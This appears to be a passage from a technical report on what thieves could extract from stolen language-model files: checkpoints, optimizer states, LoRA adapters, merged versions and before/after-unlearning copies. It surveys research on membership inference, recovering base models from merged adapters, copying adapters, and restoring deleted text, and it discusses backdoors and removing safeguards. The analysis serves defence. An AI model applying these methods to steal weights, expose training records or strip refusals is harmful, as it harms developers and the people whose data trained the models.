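A checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays may also help with fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models whose learning rate had decayed to zero, decayed to 10% of its maximum or not decayed at all. The researchers fine-tuned each model and concluded that the ones without decay were better starting points. A thief who wanted to build an assistant from a stolen base model would have reason to look for such a checkpoint.

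The useful checkpoint comes from shortly before the learning rate decays. Going back further doesn't generally help, because an early checkpoint has missed a lot of training and a high learning rate doesn't make up for that. The 2023 study compared three starting points from one pre-training run and found that the latest was best. A developer that saves checkpoints regularly will have one from shortly before the decay unless it deletes them.

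### Higher-precision weights

A full checkpoint also contains the 32-bit master weights, but their extra precision is of almost no use to someone who only wants to run the model. The Olmo-core researchers trained branches of their 166.7-billion-parameter model with working weights at different precisions. Over the last 50 steps of an 11-billion-token continuation, the branch with 8-bit working weights and the researchers' preferred rounding method had an average loss only 0.0005 higher than the 16-bit branch. Both branches kept 32-bit master weights.

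The extra digits could matter more to someone who continues training, because they hold small updates that haven't yet added up to a change in the 16-bit value. But a thief can also convert the 16-bit weights to 32 bits and continue from there. Each weight then starts with a rounding error of less than 0.4%, and new updates accumulate normally. The claim that the original digits would give a noticeably better result rests on reasoning rather than experimental findings.

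### Squared gradients as a measure of importance

The average v contains information about how much each weight matters. If small changes to a weight strongly affect the loss, its gradients tend to be large, and so is v. Researchers normally measure this sensitivity with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In its common form, they calculate the gradient gₙ for each of many training examples and add up the squares:

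F = g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²

Adam averages the gradient over a batch before squaring it, which can give a very different result from squaring each example's gradient and adding the squares. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the sum of their squares is 18, but their average is zero and so is its square. Adam's running average of squared gradients also includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were slightly different.

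*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether v could nevertheless replace F in six settings, including merging eight fine-tuned language models, removing 75% of the weights of an image classifier, and training a network on new tasks without losing old ones. Overall, v performed about as well as the Fisher diagonal. It was slightly worse for removing weights and better for merging, and it beat simple baselines such as removing weights at random. Calculating the Fisher diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the setting, while loading and rescaling v took less than a second.

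This gain has therefore been demonstrated only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. A thief could use v to decide which weights to remove from a stolen model to make it cheaper to run, or which to leave unchanged when training it for a new task. In one of the six settings, Li and colleagues used v to predict which of 22 language tasks would prepare a model well for which others, so v also contains some information about the kind of data a model was trained on.

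Adam's saved average of squared gradients may be a poorer record of which weights matter in large language models, because it usually covers a shorter period. Adam's default β₂ of 0.999 preserves 37% of a gradient's influence after 1,000 steps, but the common setting for language models is 0.95. When Li and colleagues lowered β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95 in an image test with ten successive tasks, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8%, compared with 76.0% for the Fisher diagonal. The short averaging period also makes the saved state easy to rebuild. If the developer used Muon, the checkpoint has no squared-gradient average for the hidden-layer matrices.

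A thief with the weights and some suitable text can also calculate the Fisher diagonal directly. According to Li and colleagues, this usually takes about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which is tiny compared with pre-training. The stolen average saves that work, and is more useful to a thief who has no text resembling the original training data.

### Settings and data order

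The smallest part of a checkpoint may reveal the most about how the developer works. Along with the large arrays, Olmo-core saves the configuration, step and token counters, the program's position in the training data, the state of its random-number generator and a manifest of the data. *FastPersist* also lists the learning-rate schedule among a checkpoint's usual contents. In the Olmo-core example, everything apart from the weights and averages takes up less than 0.04 GiB out of 1,863 GiB, which a thief could copy in under a minute at one megabyte a second.

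Researchers have documented that checkpoints contain these settings, but the claim that they would help a thief rests on argument alone. A configuration and schedule would spare a competitor some experiments, since choosing a learning rate for a large run by trial and error is expensive. The manifest could show which collections the developer used. The position in the data and the random state help only someone who also has the data, because they specify where to resume in the sequence but don't contain the text itself.

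### Traces of training data

The average m blends recent gradients, each of which depends on the text in its batch. With β₁ at 0.9, the latest batch supplies 10% of m and the latest 22 batches supply about 90%. In principle, someone with both m and the weights could try to recover some of that text.

In pre-training, each passage contributes very little to m. The 2024 continual pre-training study used batches of more than 2 million tokens. If the latest batch has 2 million tokens, a 1,000-token passage in it accounts for about one part in 20,000 of m. Fine-tuning is more worrying because the batches are often much smaller and the text can be private. If the latest batch has 64 conversations, each would account for about one part in 640. That is still a weak signal, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether anyone can recover text from the stored averages of a large language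 model.

In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (October 2026), Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum reconstructed training images from networks trained with Adam, Muon and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against its gradient without Adam's averages. Their attacker knows the architecture and the type of optimiser but sees only the final weights, so the study does not test what stored optimiser state reveals.

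The attack relies on a property of certain simple networks. If training continues long enough, the final weights satisfy an equation that links them to the gradients of the training examples that are hardest for the network to classify. The attacker searches for images that satisfy this equation, whose form depends on the optimiser. With SGD, the images have to account for the direction of the entire weight vector. With Muon, they typically have to match 1,998 numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. With an idealised version of Adam, the equation depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, so too many images satisfy it.

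Habani and colleagues mostly used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 500 training images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They scored the best 30 reconstructions for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical and anything above 0.4 counts as recognisable. Without added assumptions about what images look like, reconstructions from networks trained with Muon scored between 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for SGD and at most 0.25 for Adam. The gap between Muon and SGD depended partly on the amount of training. When they trained all the networks to a very low loss on only 100 images, the scores were 0.70 for Muon and 0.62 for SGD.

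Adam was consistently the most resistant to these attacks, though the researchers offer no formal guarantee of privacy. The results are also weak evidence about language models, which train on far more data and don't normally reach a near-zero loss on it.

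## Adapters: small files that depend on a base model

A full training checkpoint is the largest file in the running example's family, and an adapter is one of the smallest. Developers use adapters because fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 60 GB, compared with 16 GB for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most widely used kind of adapter. It also reports more than 12,000 LoRA models on Hugging Face at the end of 2023. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands.

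### The low-rank formula

LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns an update for some of the matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

If W has n rows and m columns, B is n by r and A is r by m, where the rank r is much smaller than n or m. The product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only (n + m)r numbers, compared with nm in W. When the model processes a vector x, A reduces it to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction that the model adds to Wx. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and training adjusts only A and B.

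Suppose the developer in the running example adapts two square attention matrices in each of the 80 layers at rank 16. Each matrix needs 2 × 10,240 × 16 = 327,680 adapter weights, so all 160 matrices need about 52 million. At 16 bits each, these weights take up about 105 MB, roughly 1/1,900 of the model's 200 GB. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy this rank-16 adapter in under two minutes.

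Many different pairs of A and B give the same product. Two adapter files can therefore contain different numbers and have exactly the same effect, so a developer who searches for copies of one file by its hash would miss the other.

### An adapter without its base

A thief with only an adapter can't run it or train it further, because it consists of corrections to the output of matrices the thief doesn't have. The adapter helps a little with the third aim, learning how the developer made the model. Like a full weight file, it reveals the base model's width and usually the number of layers. The thief can also see the adapter's rank and which matrices the developer chose to adapt.

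An adapter may also disclose something about its training data. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a program to describe adapters from their weights alone. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program identified the facial features that image adapters had been trained on with an AUC of 0.90, but the emotions expressed in language adapters' training text with an AUC of only 0.61. It was much better at judging quality, and predicted how accurately other language adapters would answer school science questions to within 0.32 percentage points on average.

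Other researchers have extracted different facts from image adapters. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated the number of training images with an average error of 0.36 images, mainly from how large the weight update was. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examines weights to find adapters made for generating child sexual abuse material, so moderators don't have to run them.

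The evidence for language adapters is weaker. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 18 public datasets in five domains, such as medicine and code. A classifier then predicted the domain of adapters from a dataset excluded from its own training. Predictions based on summary statistics of the weights were right 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but the more cautious confidence interval ran from 19% to 64%, so the result may be due to chance. Recognising a dataset included in the classifier's training was far easier, and the classifier matched every adapter to the right dataset from its weights, even when the adapters had been trained on different samples of that dataset.

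All of these methods learn from other adapters whose training data or quality is known, usually ones made for the same base model. A thief can make such adapters for a public base model but not for a private one they don't have. An adapter for a private model therefore probably reveals less on its own than the experiments suggest.

### Moving an adapter to another base

A thief who lacks the right base model might try a different one. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) says that an adapter trained on one model cannot be applied directly to another, and the matrices often have incompatible shapes. An adapter may still work on a closely related model, however. A 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describes an adapter that adds a hidden identifying response and that developers can merge into other models with the same architecture without retraining. A single planted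 response is easier to carry over than a skill, but leaked adapters may still be useful after a developer lightly updates the base model.

Researchers have also tried to convert adapters to work with less similar models, since companies want to keep their adapters when they replace a base model. Cross-LoRA aligns the main directions in the two models' weight matrices and claims to transfer adapters between different language models without data or training. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar claim for image generators, including a transfer to a smaller, distilled version of the original. *LoRA-X* (2025) reports results that are less favourable to a thief, who can't choose how the victim trained the adapter. In its tests of moving adapters between versions of an image generator, specially constrained adapters kept the intended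 style but ordinary LoRA adapters did not.

A slower approach is to train a new adapter. In *Trans-LoRA*, Wang (2024) generated synthetic examples of the task, used them to train an adapter for the new base, and reported no loss of quality and usually an improvement.

These techniques mostly help someone who already has the original base model. The image-generator method, for example, calculates how the adapter relates to the original model's weights before mapping it to the new model's weights. A thief who has only the adapter can't do that first calculation.

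### With a public base

If the victim built the adapter on a public model, the thief can download that base and run the complete model or train it further. *LoRAGuard* (2025) also considers thieves who combine a stolen adapter with others by adding or subtracting their updates. Running the model makes it easier to find out what the victim trained it for. In Rane's experiment, the classifier identified the right domain 61% of the time from the model's internal vectors and 64% from its answers.

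The fourth aim, obtaining information about people, also becomes more realistic. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, but some text is easy for any model, so the attacker compares the fine-tuned model's loss on the record with the base model's. If fine-tuning lowered the loss by an unusually large amount, the record is more likely to have been in the training data.

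Ran and colleagues tested fifteen such attacks on LoRA versions of three language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 to 10,000 news items, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. After three passes through the data, the best attack on the largest model, Llama-2, reached an AUC of 0.765 on the news, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the medical questions. The best AUC approached 1 after ten passes, which made the models worse at their tasks.

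Leakage also depended on which matrices the adapter changed. On the news data, with a similar number of adapter weights, the AUC was 0.765 when Ran and colleagues adapted every type of matrix in Llama-2 and 0.601 when they adapted only the attention matrices. The adapter in the running example changes only attention matrices, so it might leak less than most. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, reduced the best AUC by as much as 0.154 with little loss of quality.

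*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measured how many training records an attacker could identify with confidence, which an AUC doesn't show. The measure was the share of training records that an attack found while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. The paper's attack looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, where the effect of training on a text is easiest to see. On a LoRA version of Llama-2 trained on news, it found 46.7% of training records, compared with 15.8% for the best earlier attack. On encyclopedia text it found only 9.4%, and the earlier attack had a slightly higher AUC.

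Even the best of these results would leave an attacker with many false alarms if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 patient files, of which 100 were used in training. The attack would flag about 47 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about two-thirds of the flagged files would not have been in the training data.

Ilić and colleagues also compared LoRA with fine-tuning all the weights, using the same collection of news articles for each model.

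| Model | Training records found, all weights fine-tuned | Training records found, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA protected the records considerably, but less in the larger models. This comparison included models only up to 7 billion parameters, so the protection may not hold at 100 billion.

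LoRA adapters seem to resist membership inference partly because they learn less from the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The attack's AUC was 0.850 with all weights fine-tuned, 0.638 with LoRA at rank 1,024 and 0.528 at rank 256, but the lower ranks also fitted the text less well. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and cites work that found LoRA is not a robust defence when the compared models are equally useful.

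### With a stolen private base

When the base is private, a thief who steals both the base and an adapter has a specialised model that is not publicly available. The thief can run it, train it further, study the architecture and weights of both parts, and test whether particular records were in the training data. Once the thief has copied the 200 GB base, each 105 MB adapter provides another specialised model, and 1,000 adapters would take up only about half as much space as the base. A provider that loses its base therefore has to treat its store of customer adapters as much more sensitive than before.

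A thief who already has the merged model still gains something from the base, because comparing the two makes membership inference more accurate. On the medical questions, Ran and colleagues found that adding the base raised one attack's AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. *JUMP* (2026) reports a larger difference for another text-filling model. As the adapter's capacity increased, the AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.675 for an attacker with the base, but only from 0.498 to 0.544 for one without it.

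### Copying an adapter through queries

Someone can also imitate an adapter by distillation, training a new adapter on the adapted model's answers. This should be easier than imitating a whole model if the imitator has the same base model, because the imitator has only to reproduce the adapter's effect.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *StolenLoRA* on image classifiers with rank-4 adapters. They used an image generator to make pictures of the categories each classifier recognised, and sent the classifier 10,000 queries. They defined the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. When the copy used the same base model as the original, the better of their methods on each of five datasets had a success rate of 86% to 97%. With a different base, the range was 49% to 76%. The top figure in the abstract, 96.6%, comes from a test with the same base, although the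 abstract's wording suggests that it also applies to different bases.

Sharing the base model seems to matter more than how sophisticated the attack is. Even KnockoffNets, an older method, achieved 77% to 93% with the same base but only 8% to 49% with a different one. As a defence, Wang and colleagues trained two adapters to be accurate but to give different probabilities, and chose between them at random for each query. On one dataset this cut the accuracy of the KnockoffNets copy from 71% to 21%, but their own strongest attack lost only about 10 percentage points.

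*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a provider that fine-tunes its adapter on a data owner's private examples. Existing protocols for hiding those examples show the data owner some intermediate results, so the data owner sees more than a customer would. The researchers used RoBERTa-large, an older language model, for four classification tasks. From the model's internal vectors for just 32 examples, the data owner could train a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs in one task.

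When the data owner saw only the scores for each answer, the copies agreed with the adapter on about 94% of inputs. Much of that agreement was possible without the attack, because a model that the data owner trained alone agreed with the adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs in the three easier tasks. The attack made more difference in the hardest task, where the copies agreed with the adapter on 82.9% to 93.0% of inputs and the data owner's own model on at most 72.4%.

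Both studies copied classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, so their results are weak evidence of how many queries it would take to copy an adapter that gives a 100-billion-parameter assistant its manner, skills and safeguards.

### Who holds adapters and what they want to protect

A customer may train an adapter on its own data or pay a provider to do it. Cloud providers often store adapters for many customers, since a server can keep one copy of the base in memory and calculate Wx + BAx with a different A and B for each request. In the running example, 100 adapters would add 10.5 GB to the 200 GB base. Phone makers can also install one small base model on a device with separate adapters for different tasks, but every buyer then has a copy of the files.

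The owner of a private base mainly wants to stop people from running it without permission. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a way to do this on devices whose users can inspect the memory. It encrypts both the base and the adapters and keeps the keys in protected hardware. It also ships parts of the base with the adapters, so only an authorised user can restore the model's normal behaviour. A decrypted adapter would therefore be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. The paper claims practical resistance to attempts to rebuild the weights, but no cryptographic guarantee. It does not cover leaked keys or physical attacks on the hardware.

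If the base model is public, encrypting it doesn't protect the adapter, so the adapter's owner needs to keep the adapter secret or at least be able to trace it. Watermarks don't prevent theft, but they can help the owner prove it. *SEAL* (2025) treats adapter weights as intellectual property in their own right and hides an identifying message in them. LoRAGuard trains a watermark that the owner can detect by querying a suspect model, even if the thief subtracted the adapter instead of adding it.

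Theft of an adapter can also expose the customer whose data trained it. Wang's *Trans-LoRA* paper notes that cloud providers may host a client's adapter without being allowed to host the client's data. Someone who steals the adapter and base from the provider can still use membership inference to test whether particular records were in the training data, even though the provider never stored them. Customers also face a separate danger from adapters they download. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that a tampered adapter can pass an audit on the unquantised base and then change targeted decisions once the base is quantised.

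Merging an adapter into its base can create a conflict between the adapter's owner and the base's owner. A company that licenses a private base might want to distribute only merged models, so that there is no separate 105 MB adapter file to steal. The base's owner has reason to refuse, because anyone who collected several of those merged models might be able to recover the base, as Horwitz and colleagues showed.

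## What several versions reveal together

Merging an adapter into its base model hides the adapter only from people who have no related model to compare. Anyone who also has the base can subtract it from the merged model, as in the five-file example, to get exactly the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Neither file is enough alone, because the base predates the fine-tuning and the merged model contains only the sum of the old weights and the changes. The difference also shows which matrices were trained, since the others are identical in both files. In the running example, the adapter changes 160 matrices containing 16.8 billion weights in total and leaves the other 83 billion weights the same.

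A thief can also compare two merged models without having their base. If the two adapters add M₁ and M₂ to the same base matrix W, then

W′₁ − W′₂ = (W + M₁) − (W + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

Subtracting one merged model from another cancels the base and leaves only the difference between their updates. With enough merged models, a thief can separate the updates, then subtract one from its merged model to get the base.

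### Recovering a base from merged models

Horwitz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a method called Spectral DeTuning. Their attacker has n merged models that share a base, but neither the base itself nor any separate adapter. For each adapted matrix, the method looks for one shared matrix W and n updates M₁ to Mₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

‖W′₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + … + ‖W′ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖², where every Mᵢ has rank r or less

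The double bars denote the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The method starts with the average of the merged matrices as its estimate of W. It then alternates between finding the best low-rank updates for the current W and finding the best W for those updates.

The problem is solvable because the adapters have limited rank. A rank-16 update to a 10,240 by 10,240 matrix can change the output in only 16 independent directions out of 10,240. A thief with one merged model can't tell which 16. The difference between two merged models shows the 32 directions that the two adapters use, but not which belong to which adapter. The difference between the first model and a third also contains the first adapter's 16 directions. Two unrelated sets of 16 directions almost never overlap in such a large space, so any directions that appear in both differences belong to the first adapter. With exact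 numbers and unrelated adapters, three models would be enough in principle. Real adapters for similar tasks may share directions, which could be one reason the experiments used more.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer (ViT, an image classifier), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. They collected 15 adapters for each, with two sets for Mistral, one from training on example conversations and one from further training on preferences between answers. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from CivitAI, a public marketplace, so the method also worked on adapters other people had made for their own purposes. They repeated each experiment ten times with randomly chosen models.

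| Source model | Merged models used | Typical error per weight before recovery | After recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The "before" column gives the error from using one of the merged models as the base. The figures are converted from the paper's measure, which averages the logarithm of each layer's squared error, so a few badly recovered layers would hardly affect them. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. Compared with images from the original Stable Diffusion, images from the fine-tuned versions scored 0.514 on a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, and images from the recovered model scored 0.009.

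The recovered weights are more accurate than a 16-bit file could be, so the merged models in the experiments must have had higher precision. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a weight near 0.01 by up to 0.00003, which is more than the typical weight change in the Mistral models trained on preferences. A thief with 16-bit merged models would therefore recover a less exact base. The study reports no test of how much worse that base would perform.

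The method needs little computing power because it handles each matrix separately and never runs the model. It also needs no training data.

### Conditions and defences

Spectral DeTuning requires several merged models with a common base and low-rank updates. When Horwitz and colleagues raised the rank of the ViT adapters from 16 to 32, recovery with five models became much worse. The typical error was about 0.004 in one set of results and 0.00002 in another. Rank 32 is about 4% of that ViT's width of 768, while the rank-16 adapter in the running example is 0.16% of its model's width. If recovery depends on this proportion, large models with small adapters are more exposed than the ViT was.

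The other conditions are less strict than they seem. An attacker who doesn't know the ranks can estimate them from the differences between pairs of models. The researchers did this correctly in hundreds of combinations, and recovered Stable Diffusion fairly well from six adapters with ranks between 8 and 100. An unrelated model in the collection is also easy to spot, because its difference from the others isn't low-rank.

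The method doesn't apply to models whose developer fine-tuned all the weights, because full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had published several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA. The attack more obviously threatens a company that merges customers' adapters into a private base model and delivers the merged models.

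Five merged copies of the running example add up to 1 TB, but only the 160 adapted matrices differ between them, and at 16 bits these take up 34 GB per version. A thief could therefore take one complete model and just those matrices from the other four, about 334 GB in total. At one megabyte a second, that would take 3.9 days to copy instead of 11.6. By comparing the five versions, the thief may be able to recover the base model, and then subtract it from each version to get every adapter's update.

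Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but suggested that developers might find a way to train adapters so that an attacker would need an impractical number of them. *LoREnc*, the encryption scheme for adapters and bases on users' devices, reports a test against Spectral DeTuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5. LoREnc removes the four strongest directions from each base matrix and adds them to the authorised adapters, which it then encrypts. The error of the recovered base stayed high as the attacker collected more adapters, although the paper shows this only in a graph. Two simpler ways of choosing what to hide failed. LoREnc added 0.19% more parameters and 0.22% more running time for the part of the model that the researchers timed on a phone.

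LoREnc gave weaker protection against an attacker who repairs the damaged base by training it. On a measure of how well images match their prompts, the original model scored 0.267 and the damaged one 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the damaged model's score to 0.231, which closes about three-quarters of the gap. The scheme also protects only the copies on users' devices, so someone who breaks into the developer's storage can take the original base.

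### Finding out what a model was trained for

A thief who has versions from before and after fine-tuning can try to learn what the developer wanted the model to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow speciality. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Others gave bad medical or financial advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

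The researchers compared activations, the internal vectors a model calculates as it reads. They gave both versions the first few words of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations halfway through the network. Translating this average into words produced terms such as "culinary" for the cake model. When they added an amplified copy of the average to the model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training data.

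Given these results and five chances to question both versions, GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. With the results, it also worked out most of the specifics for 30% of the models, compared with 1% from questions alone. The thief doesn't need the version from immediately before the fine-tuning. In ten cases where the researchers used the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned, the traces were weaker but GPT-5 did about as well.

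Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a base model into a general assistant, left little or no trace. The finished assistant in the running example would therefore reveal little this way, while a version specialised for one customer might reveal a lot. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text mostly hid the speciality, but in one of three models it noticeably weakened what the model learned.

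Other researchers work directly from the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the strongest directions in the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights correspond to the main abilities that fine-tuning added. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated such directions into words to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They planted five kinds in a 4-billion-parameter model, including a fixed reply, a habit of steering answers towards one topic, and a negative view of one person. Variations in training brought the total to 12 test cases, and in 11 of them their best method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten.

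That result compares methods but does not provide a finished detector, because the researchers had to know the right word to score the lists. Their control models also revealed some false leads. For example, one method ranked the trigger highly in a model that had seen it in training but had no backdoor. The techniques are still useful to defenders, since a company can compare a supplier's fine-tuned model with the public base before using it.

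### Approximating the fine-tuning data

Recovering the data is harder than recovering the purpose. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for public text that would have the same effect as the original data. Their method has the fine-tuned model label a large collection of text, then calculates how training on each passage would change the base model's weights. It then chooses a set of passages whose combined change points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

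In the main test, the researchers selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on them. The copy sorted news articles into four categories with 80% accuracy. Training on randomly chosen passages gave 66%, and training on the real data gave 88%. Results were weaker on two other tasks, with 60% on an encyclopedia task with 14 categories (88% with the real data) and 64% on judging film reviews (81% with the real data).

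They also tried general web text with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The selected text gave 2.3, random text 3.3 and the real data 2.0. But in a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing passages by perplexity alone worked almost as well as the researchers' method, at 2.63 compared with 2.61.

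The thief gets substitute data that can train a similar model, but does not recover the victim's data. By the paper's measure of distance in meaning, the selected news passages were hardly closer to the real ones than random passages were (1.07 compared with 1.11). A substitute harms a company whose main advantage is its fine-tuning data much more than it harms the people whose records are in the data. The privacy risk increases if the collection that the thief searches contains the real data. When Morris and colleagues mixed real data into the collection, the method did better as the share of real data rose.

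### Copies from before and after unlearning

A developer may have to remove particular data from a model, for example after a person exercises a legal right to deletion. Removing the data is called machine unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains without the data, so the new model contains nothing learned from them. But comparing the new model with the old one can show what the developer removed.

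Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on text. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage, such as the first half of a sentence, and tries to complete it word for word. A simple attack asks the old model to continue. The stronger attack gives each possible next token a score based on its probability in the old model, p_old, and in the new one, p_new:

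score = log p_new + s × (log p_old − log p_new)

The setting s determines how much weight the difference gets. Suppose the old model gives "Monday" a probability of 30% and "Tuesday" 20%, while the new model gives them 30% and 5%. The old model alone would choose "Monday". But only "Tuesday" became less likely when the developer removed the passage, so "Tuesday" scores higher than "Monday" when s is 2. The attack excludes tokens that the old model considers very unlikely, which keeps the text coherent.

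The researchers fine-tuned two language models on three collections of text and then repeated the fine-tuning without part of the data, usually 10%. The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

| Deleted text | Model | New copy alone | Old copy alone | Both copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
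| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented biographies | Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

With synthetic medical records, the rate rose from 14% with the old copy to 21% with both. Much of the risk in all of these results comes from the old copy alone, so a developer that honours a deletion request but keeps the earlier model in storage has left most of the risk in place. The second copy matters most when someone stole the old model some time ago, because getting the new one lets the thief learn more from the old one.

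Having both copies helped less when the old model had trained on the data for longer, because the old model alone could then reproduce more of the text. The experiments removed only fine-tuning data, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a passage that appeared once among trillions of pre-training tokens.

Similar leaks exist outside language models. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reconstructs a deleted photograph from simple image classifiers trained with and without it, and *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how to infer from weight differences which category of data a developer removed. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, argues that attackers often can't access both versions. This objection is reasonable for a service that has replaced its old model, but it doesn't apply to theft from a developer whose storage contains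 both.

Some common defences don't work against stolen weights. Another survey, *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), recommends showing users only the few most likely answers, but a thief with both models can calculate every probability. It also suggests postponing unlearning and adding noise during training. Wu and colleagues found that enough noise reduced their attack's success to roughly that of using the old copy alone, but left the model barely better than one without the fine-tuning. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted reduced the attack's success only slightly.

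### Base models and versions trained not to refuse

Earlier versions may also lack safeguards that the finished model has, which is why Horwitz and colleagues targeted the base model. They point out that developers often publish only the aligned version, assuming that nobody can recover the original, and warn of catastrophic consequences if someone did so with future superhuman models. Their Mistral experiments effectively reversed the alignment training.

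A base model is awkward to use, though, because it continues text instead of following instructions. A version trained not to refuse is more convenient for a thief. Developers make such versions to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, so these versions have an assistant's skills but answer any request. They naturally seem to be the most dangerous files in the family.

There is good reason to believe the usual reply, that anyone who has the finished weights can fine-tune the safeguards away. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a backdoor that made their model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and they trained this backdoor both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. Some of the models that Minder and colleagues examined had become generally misaligned after training only on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or investments. Fine-tuning also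 takes little computation. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning the running example on 5 million tokens would take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about two hours' work for one chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, although holding the model would take several chips.

A no-refusal version therefore adds fairly little for a thief who already has the finished assistant. It saves some work and avoids the risk that the thief's own fine-tuning might leave some refusals in place or make the model less capable. The same goes for openly released weights. If the thief has only had API access, a no-refusal version is probably the worst single file for the developer to lose, because it works without further training.

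The reply also fails if the finished model lacks dangerous knowledge rather than refusing to share it. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, but it can restore information removed by exact unlearning only if the thief has that information from elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the old models completed up to 38% of the deleted passages, and the new ones completed almost none. If a developer removed hazardous biology from a model in this way, the earlier version would contain information that a thief couldn't recreate from the later one.

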